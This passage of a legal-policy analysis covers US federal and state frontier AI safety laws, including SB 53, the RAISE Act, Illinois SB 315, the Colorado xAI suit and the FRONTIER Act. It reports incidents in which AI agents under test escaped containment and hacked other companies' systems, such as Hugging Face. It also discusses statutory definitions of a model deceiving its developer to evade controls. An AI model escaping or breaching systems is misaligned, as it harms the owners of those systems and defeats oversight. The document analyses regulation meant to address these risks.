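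Warner has divided the work in roughly the same way. The FTC would run the access rules in the AI AGENT Act, while a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would have the National Security Agency lead compulsory testing of frontier models before release. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the tests as a way to determine risk and lists no power to block a model that does badly, so the bill may not require developers to get a licence.

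### The Jayapal charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework, released on October 1, 2026, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to operate, and that single charter would cover both market structure and safety. The proposal is modeled on national bank charters and on federal testing of nuclear materials and dangerous weapons, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026).

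Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

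Under Representative Jayapal's proposal, a chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Amazon owns both. It rents out computing power, offers AI models through a service called Bedrock and develops its own models, called Nova. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal confirmed on December 1 that Amazon Web Services would have to choose one business and sell the other.

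The framework takes the entry licence and the separation of businesses from the utility tradition, but little else. Broadband Breakfast lists no general duty to serve and no approval of prices, so a chartered developer could apparently still refuse a dangerous customer. That selection is sensible for safety, because the testing, approval and shutdown powers would provide most of the protection.

Some of the terms would be hard to apply. Jayapal wrote in *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum newsletter, 2026) that the charter would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any that could help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". Almost any capable model can help someone write a fraudulent email, so the ban, read literally, would cover the whole industry. The role for Congress also differs from the banking model, in which a Treasury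 official grants national charters. If Congress had to pass a law to approve each large developer, a company could lose its right to operate because the House and Senate were deadlocked over something else.

As of late November 2026, the framework was not yet a bill and did not define "AI company". Warner's bill was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau and colleagues report that it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take. Some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would encroach on their committees.

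## Grounding a safety law in a state's police power

While the federal bills are pending in Congress, three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. They used the police power, which did not require them to classify the companies as utilities first. States used the same power in the nineteenth century to shut down breweries and to stop unqualified people from practising medicine.

### Breweries, doctors, vaccines and bakers

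Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal there. Three years later Kansas voters banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The building was worth about $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 as anything else. Mugler kept brewing, and a court fined him.

In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a brewer's conviction under a state prohibition law. Justice John Marshall Harlan found it enough that the legislature considered drink harmful to public health, morals and safety. He did not ask whether brewing was affected with a public interest, although the Court had decided *Munn* only ten years before. Mugler had invested while brewing was legal, but that did not protect him, because Kansas had never promised to leave the law unchanged. A developer that bought its chips before a safety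 law passed would be in much the same position. Harlan also said that judges should strike down a supposed health law with "no real or substantial relation" to health.

*Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) is the closest precedent for the example statute's licence duty. Frank Dent had practised medicine for about six years when West Virginia began to require a certificate from its board of health. Applicants could qualify with any one of a degree from a reputable medical college, ten years of practice in the state or a pass in an examination. The board rejected Dent's degree from a Cincinnati college, and a court fined him for continuing to treat patients. Justice Field, who had dissented in *Munn*, wrote the unanimous opinion against him. Field held that a state may set demanding qualifications if they suit the profession and people can attain them "by reasonable study or application".

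An AI licence could fail that last condition. If a regulator demanded proof that a model could never help a criminal, no developer could supply it, and the licence would in effect be a ban. States can ban dangerous products, as Kansas did, but a legislature that wants a ban should defend it as one. A licence that required specified tests and adequate security would easily satisfy *Dent*.

Developers will also argue that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Henning Jacobson made a similar argument about vaccination. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Jacobson refused and offered to prove that vaccination was useless and dangerous, but the trial judge excluded the evidence and the court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. Justice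 Harlan wrote for the majority that the legislature must have known medical opinion was divided, and that the legislature, not a jury, had to choose between the theories.

*Jacobson* is less helpful to a state when a challenge rests on something other than due process. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked New York's pandemic limits on religious services without deferring to officials nearly as much as it had in *Jacobson*. A state can cite *Jacobson* against a developer that disputes the science behind a safety law, but not with much confidence against one that claims the law violates free speech.

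Two months after *Jacobson*, in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a state limit on bakery workers' hours by five votes to four. New York had set the limit at ten hours a day and sixty a week, partly on the ground that long hours among flour dust damaged the workers' lungs. Justice Rufus Peckham thought baking no unhealthier than many other trades, saw no link between a baker's hours and the quality of the bread, and suspected that the legislature had "other motives". Harlan, dissenting, cited medical writers who said that bakers had inflamed lungs and rarely lived past fifty.

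Even Peckham objected only to the bakery law's limit on hours. He said its other sections, which regulated drains, ceilings and washrooms and provided for inspectors, might be "wise and valid". Courts abandoned *Lochner* in the 1930s, and under rational-basis review they would now accept weaker evidence than Harlan's. But a legislature should still avoid calling the service duty a safety measure, because a state court that applied a stricter test under its own constitution might reject a price cap in a safety law much as Peckham rejected the limit on hours.

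### Three frontier safety laws

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

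A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model it must summarise its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm to which a model contributes by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The act also protects employees who report such dangers.

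New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments define large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The two laws differ mainly in who administers them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. The department could therefore respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature, whereas SB 53 gives no California agency a general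 power to write safety rules.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
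| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives New York's reporting deadline. Hochul's office announced the New York penalties when she signed the bill, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports the Illinois penalties.

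An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, shows how the audits are meant to work. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and describes any material failure to comply, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The example statute is stricter because it requires the developer to pass the audit. In Illinois, a developer that receives a bad report has still met its duty to be audited, although the attorney general could use the report to seek a penalty for what the auditor found.

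None of these laws sets a level of safety. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. Companies that promise more risk more fines, so the law may push them towards vague frameworks. The Illinois audits do not solve this, because they check that companies comply "with their own standards", in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's department could perhaps reduce the problem by writing rules about what a framework must contain.

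The engrossed Illinois bill also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the agency no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a company that earns at least $500 million.

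### What the legislature should put on record

A state can defend a safety law against a due process claim without any findings of fact, because rational-basis review lets a court supply the reasons. Findings help more against the other challenges. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on AI discrimination, it argued that the law's benefits were speculative, partly because the statute "contains no findings and cites no evidence" of the harm it addressed (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

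SB 53 is better supported by its findings. They record that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The legislature could only forecast the danger itself, finding "concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking and loss of control. The engrossed Illinois bill has no findings section.

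A legislature acting now can also cite actual incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The findings should give the date of each incident, what the agents did, whose systems they entered and the state's source. A developer's own disclosure is the best source because the company will find it hard to dispute in court.

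The findings should then connect the incidents to particular duties. The Hugging Face attack supports requiring prompt incident reports and audits of containment, but it is weak evidence for needing a licence that applies only to releases. A legislature could either extend the licence to the testing of very capable models or justify a release-only licence with other evidence, such as tests of how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen.

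They should also identify a local interest. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so New York could record that testing by a California company had harmed a New York business. They should not exaggerate the harm, because a break-in is far less serious than 50 deaths. The incidents prove that containment can fail at a leading developer. The legislature is entitled to infer that such a failure could lead to a catastrophe, but it should present this as an inference.

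The same incident reveals a gap in the laws already passed. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only risks involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage qualify as catastrophic. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that escaped and hacked another company without hurting anyone might fit none of these descriptions. The engrossed Illinois bill uses the same definition. A finding about Hugging Face would justify a broader definition that covers any unauthorised entry by a model into someone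 else's systems.

SB 53's penalty clause has another gap. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing that penalty.

### A model trained in another state

The Supreme Court reads Congress's power over interstate commerce as implicitly limiting state laws, even where Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. Its strictest rule forbids laws that discriminate by favouring a state's own businesses over out-of-state competitors, and courts almost always strike such laws down.

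The example statute does not discriminate against out-of-state companies, because its thresholds are the same for everyone. If New York applied it, nearly every company affected might be from California, but that alone would not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations although Maryland had no oil producers of its own. But a legislature could easily make the statute discriminatory by accident, for instance by requiring auditors to be based in the state or by exempting developers that build data centres there.

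A neutral law can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in the state so that the boxes would show where the melons came from. The company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, though it already had one 31 miles away in California. The Court held that Arizona's interest in the reputation of its melons did not justify that expense.

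*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) matters most for AI because California had regulated how people in other states made a product. Its voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so the cost of compliance fell mainly on farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business outside its borders. All nine justices agreed that no such general rule exists. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws affect how people behave in other states.

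Four justices, including Gorsuch, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other five thought they had, but one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, believed judges cannot weigh economic costs against the moral interest in treating animals humanely, so the producers lost five to four. Six justices would let courts apply *Pike*'s balancing test even where the benefit is not economic. A developer can therefore bring a *Pike* claim, but the state could cite the prevention of deaths, which is a more familiar benefit for judges to weigh than the welfare of pigs in Iowa.

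Suppose New York passed the example statute and a California company trained its model in Texas. New York could require disclosure, an audit and a licence as conditions for offering the model to New Yorkers, much as California set conditions for selling pork. An auditor would have to examine the company's work in Texas, but California's pork rules also provide for inspections of farms in other states.

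New York would have a weaker case if the company had no customers or operations in the state. In a footnote, Gorsuch left open whether a state may directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to it, and xAI's complaint relies on that footnote. A state can generally punish someone outside its borders who causes harm inside them, so New York could probably act after an escaped agent damaged a New York company. Requiring audits in advance from a developer that had never done business there would be harder to defend. The RAISE Act avoids the issue by covering only models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 has no such limit, but xAI's complaint lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as headquartered in California, so California is mostly regulating companies based there.

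xAI also objects to the reach of Colorado's law within other states. The law protected any Colorado resident, wherever that person was. If a clinic in another state used xAI's model to make a decision about a visiting Coloradan, xAI might be liable even though it had signed the contract with the clinic somewhere else. This is the strongest part of its commerce argument, and a safety law can avoid it by depending on where the developer offers the model and not on who eventually feels its effects.

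On the burden, developers will argue that they cannot make a separate model for each state, whereas a farmer can set aside some pens to meet one state's rules. xAI says that complying with Colorado's law might mean retraining its model and changing the product nationwide. It compares AI to railways and highways, which need uniform rules. The Court has sometimes struck down state safety laws on that ground. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), it struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck travelling between the two states might have had to stop and change them.

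The three frontier laws have no such conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework could satisfy all three states. California may also designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply by following that rule. A conflict would arise if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited.

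The licence carries a greater risk than the other safety duties because a refusal could hold up a product nationwide. An auditor's fee, by contrast, is a modest burden for companies as large as those the statutes cover. To reduce the licence's risk, the state should control only release within its borders and let the developer launch elsewhere while the application is pending. Technology companies already launch products elsewhere while holding them back from Europe.

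### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which attacked state AI laws as a "patchwork" and set out to discourage them. The order did not itself invalidate any state law, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) notes, and it could not have done so. The Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, but a president's policy is neither, so he can override a state law only with a power that Congress or the Constitution has given him.

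The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that Texas should reconsider the convictions of some Mexican nationals. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's rules on repeated appeals, because neither Congress nor any treaty had authorised the president to turn the ruling into domestic law.

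Congress can displace state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the executive order on AI with the federal statutes that bar states from regulating airline fares and limit their control of car emissions. A draft federal bill would likewise bar states from regulating how companies develop models. Wilson Elser's *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (2026) reports that the order followed two failed attempts in Congress in 2025 to suspend state AI laws, and that states can keep enforcing their laws until a court blocks them.

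The order instead told federal agencies to pressure states, starting in the courts. In January 2026 the attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The task force can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with an existing federal regulation, but it has to persuade a judge, and the order creates no new law for the judge to apply.

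The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband grants, which Mondaq put at about $21 billion, from states with AI laws it considers "onerous". But Congress created the broadband programme, and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) that the executive has limited power to change the conditions of such grants on its own. The Supreme Court also requires grant conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The connection between rural internet access and a report about a dangerous model is hard to see, though a state that depends on the grant may not want to spend years proving that the condition is invalid.

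The order also told the chair of the FCC to open an inquiry into a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would come closest to SB 53, but its legal basis is weak because the FCC has treated AI capabilities as information services, which it cannot regulate as common carriage. When the FCC tried to block state net neutrality laws after giving up its authority over broadband, a federal appeals court ruled in *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) that an agency cannot displace state law in an area it has no power to regulate. To override state AI laws, the FCC would need to find authority in another part of the communications statute.

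The FTC had to explain when state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement, which Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* describes as not binding. The FTC's theory is that a company might deceive its users by adjusting its model to comply with a state discrimination law. Even if that is right, the theory has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety framework or report a model's escape.

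The administration has also used less formal pressure. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah a one-page memo opposing a Republican-sponsored frontier safety bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. Roll Call reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in the memo and gave no legal reasons. New York and Illinois still completed their frontier laws after the order. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal safety testing that would leave state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

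### The Colorado suit

The federal government took the task force's policy to court on April 24, 2026, when it asked to join xAI's suit challenging Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205. The law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the federal government's first intervention against a state AI law.

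xAI's complaint raised free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The Justice Department based its own case on equal protection. It argued that Colorado was making companies correct for unintended differences between groups while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Neither argument would apply to a law that requires every large developer to guard against mass deaths. A win for the Justice Department on that ground would therefore say little about SB 53, while a ruling for xAI on commerce could matter a great deal.

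No court has decided either question. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that Colorado would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. On May 14 Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops the duty of reasonable care and mainly requires notices, explanations and human review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the April order also covers the replacement. The new law's main duties begin on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general may have to wait longer to enforce them.

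Colorado adopted its final rules in the second half of November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that this gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction and amend its complaint, so the deadline falls around the middle of December. The firm adds that xAI might not file.

The executive order's threat of federal litigation probably added to the pressure on Colorado to retreat, but the state's leaders already had doubts about the law. The governor had expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already delayed it once. A state whose leaders support its law might hold out longer, especially if that law resembles those of other states and cites real incidents.

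### The duties a state can impose

A state's police power clearly allows it to impose the disclosure duty, and three states have done so. Commerce Clause objections are weak, and the main legal risk is a claim that the duty compels speech. Trade secrets and security also need protection, which SB 53 provides by allowing redactions.

The audit duty is nearly as secure. Illinois has enacted a version of it, and courts upheld inspection laws even in the years when they were striking down limits on wages and hours. The state should require auditors to test specified safeguards, including containment during testing, and not just check whether a company has followed its own framework.

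States may also require a licence, although none has yet done so for frontier models. *Dent* supports a licensing requirement if its standards relate to safety and are attainable. The statute should also set a deadline for decisions and require the regulator to give reasons for a refusal. Montana would first have to repeal or override its right-to-compute act.

The service duty is the hardest to justify as part of a safety law. A state may regulate prices and access under its police power, since *Nebbia* removed the old constitutional barrier, but it should support the duty with economic evidence and limit it to customers in the state. New York could cap what a developer charges a hospital in Buffalo, but not one in Houston. The Supreme Court has struck down liquor laws that tied a seller's prices in one state to its prices in others, and *Ross* did not overrule those decisions.

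## Grounding a safety law in federal power

Unlike a state, Congress could set a developer's prices across the whole country. It could also require the same audit or licence of every developer, wherever the training takes place, if its power over interstate commerce reaches that far.

### Training and selling as interstate commerce

A San Francisco company that charges a customer in Ohio for access to a model is plainly engaged in interstate commerce. Whether training a model counts is less clear, because a company can train one in a single building and never sell it. Yet some of the worst risks arise before any sale. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

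*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) settles most of the doubt. California let patients grow cannabis for their own medical use, but federal agents destroyed six plants belonging to Diane Monson, a patient who had sold nothing. She and another patient, Angel Raich, sued and lost six to three in the Supreme Court. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress may regulate a purely local activity if it belongs to an economic "class of activities" that together substantially affect an interstate market. The government needed only a rational basis for thinking that home-grown cannabis would reach the wider market and undermine federal controls, not proof that it would.

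Federal regulation is much easier to justify for training a frontier model than for growing six plants. A large training run is very expensive, uses chips and equipment from many places, and produces a file that anyone who holds it can copy across the country. A developer that keeps a model to itself will often use it to write software or build the next model it sells. If Congress could regulate only sales, its law would not cover that internal use, which is the kind of gap Stevens allowed Congress to close.

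*Raich* also upheld a complete ban, so the commerce power would support even a permanent prohibition on "superintelligence", although developers could object to it on other grounds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced such a prohibition in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The gun law in *Lopez* failed partly because it covered mere possession and did not require any link between the gun and interstate commerce. The main safety bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes a commerce link in its definitions to avoid the same problem. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and uses similar words in its definitions of deployment, development spending and auditors.

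Under the commerce power, Congress can regulate activity but cannot order people to begin it. Chief Justice Roberts drew this distinction in *NFIB*, and the four dissenters also accepted it. The audit and licence duties in the example statute are within this limit because they apply only to companies that have chosen to train models. The service duty is also within it if the developer already sells the model. If Congress ordered a developer to start selling access to a model trained solely for its own use, the government would argue that the company was already active in AI. Roberts rejected a similar argument about the uninsured, whom the government had described as active in health care because nearly everyone needs a doctor eventually. A federal duty to serve should therefore cover only models that a developer has put on the market.

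Congress also cannot make state officials run a federal programme. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of gun buyers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports and enforcing the law.

### Permission before use: aircraft, drugs and reactors

Federal law already requires approval before a company sells a new drug, puts a new type of airliner into service or runs a nuclear reactor. Congress's power to pass those statutes is well established, so their wording matters more to a drafter.

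Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write "minimum standards required in the interest of safety." The agency then certifies a design if the aircraft meets those standards, is "properly designed and manufactured," and "performs properly." Each aircraft also needs a certificate showing that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. This system depends on tests that predict how an aircraft will behave in the air. An AI regulator could copy the procedure but would have fewer reliable tests.

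The drug statute puts the burden of proof on the applicant and describes the evidence it must provide. The Food and Drug Administration must refuse to approve a drug if the company has not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe, or lacks "substantial evidence" that it works. The first phrase would suit AI well because the testing duty would expand as researchers invent better tests, without an amendment.

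Drug law also shows why a statute should specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the 1938 act, a company could generally start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress required companies to get the agency's approval first. Letting AI models be released by default would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it would let a dangerous model through whenever the regulator was short of staff.

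Nuclear law gives its regulator the most freedom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a reactor if that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety, and it must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection". Congress never defined "adequate". In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when requiring safety measures beyond that level.

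A reactor traditionally needed one permit for construction and a separate licence for operation. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), unions challenged a permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit because the government had not yet resolved important safety questions. The Supreme Court upheld the permit seven to two, since the builder would still need a full safety finding before operating the plant. Congress could likewise let a developer begin training a model before the safety evidence is complete and require a full finding before release. Unlike a half-built reactor, which has no fuel and cannot melt down, a half-trained model might already be able to attack other computers, so the early permit would need conditions on containment and security.

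### What Congress has to write down

Congress may leave technical detail to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935. It applied the rule again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned charges on telecommunications companies that subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had to cap the amount the FCC could raise. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, held that it was enough for the statute to make clear the policy the agency had to pursue and the limits of its authority. The statute allowed the FCC to raise only what was "sufficient" for the programmes Congress had described.

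An AI statute could pass this test without listing every forbidden capability. An instruction to regulate AI "in the public interest" would invite objections from the three dissenters, and perhaps from others. An instruction to prevent defined catastrophes, applied to a defined group of developers, would be legally much safer.

*Consumers' Research* also supports using private auditors. The Court allowed a private company to calculate how much money the FCC's fund needed because the FCC kept the final decision. In *Carter Coal*, by contrast, the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Congress can let a private auditor examine a developer and recommend changes, but a government official should decide whether the recommendations are binding.

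In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to exercise a power of great economic and political importance. The Court found no such authorization in the old clause about the "best system of emission reduction" that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to move electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. A regulator that relied on a consumer-protection or telecommunications law to license AI would probably lose for the same reason.

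The rule also applies to schemes that look modest. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers confidentially register their most advanced models, disclosing the computing power and data they used, the tests they ran and the risks they know of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could block its commercial sale by suspending its registration. Registration would not require a model to meet any particular safety standard, but a power to suspend a model because it is dangerous is a power to ban it, and Congress would have to grant that power expressly.

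In the third case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for federal monitors on their boats. The statute allowed monitors but did not clearly settle who paid. The Supreme Court used the dispute to end the judicial deference that the FCC had once relied on in its broadband rulings. Congress can still write discretion into a statute, for example by telling an agency to define a term or to require "appropriate" safeguards.

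The FRONTIER Act has a gap of this kind. In a passage about licensing auditors, it tells the regulator to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The regulator might read those words as allowing it to make a developer fix a dangerous model, but a developer would say that they refer only to auditors. If Congress wants the regulator to have that power over developers, it should say so, because no court would have to accept the agency's reading.

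The example statute's licensing clause might let the regulator block a model's release if it finds an unreasonable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths. It might also let the regulator define the required tests by rule. The statute would then specify the regulator's power and the harm that justifies using it, and leave the scientific questions to the regulator.

### The Great American AI Act and its rivals

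Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. They later split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, carries over the draft's safety provisions but changes many of them.

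The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its own plan in August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which gives the government a larger role as examiner. An older Carnegie Endowment proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), deals mainly with which companies a law should cover and deliberately leaves open what the law should require of them.

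The terms of the June draft described below come from DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The terms of the FRONTIER Act come from its text and from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint | Carnegie proposal |
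|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Developers of models at or above 10^26 operations that spend at least $100 million a year on training | Anyone spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development |
| Standard | Developer's own framework, which auditors check for adequacy | Framework must meet federal minimum rules; for the largest developers, auditors ask whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Federal minimum standards in five areas of risk | Open, from disclosure to nuclear-style control |
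| Audit | Licensed private auditors every six months | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest developers, continuing assessment by licensed auditors | Government examiners, with private auditors added later | Independent audits are one option |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, rising to $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Penalties set by statute, no amount given | None proposed |
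| Preemption | State laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | State duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reports | Federal compliance satisfies equivalent or weaker state rules | Not addressed |

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor way to identify dangerous developers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding even though its training compute almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Developers can also improve results without adding to training compute, by letting a model compute for longer before it answers or by running many small models together. A test based on the company's spending would cover all these cases, as well as risks that have little to do with any one model, such as careless vetting of staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede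 that it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act uses both tests, but spending matters only once a company meets the compute test. A developer that spent $2 billion a year on models just below 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the bill. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a serious mistake if training becomes more efficient. ARI would let the regulator adjust the figure and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Carnegie's sample definition has a different problem, because it refers to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and after *Loper Bright* a judge would have to decide what that means.

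**Standard.** The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws because the regulator would set minimum requirements for the frameworks that developers now write largely as they please. Its test for the largest developers is more doubtful, because it treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to kill 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, and a developer could argue that faster medical research would save many more. Under the nuclear standard of adequate protection, cheap electricity would not justify a reactor that posed a similar danger.

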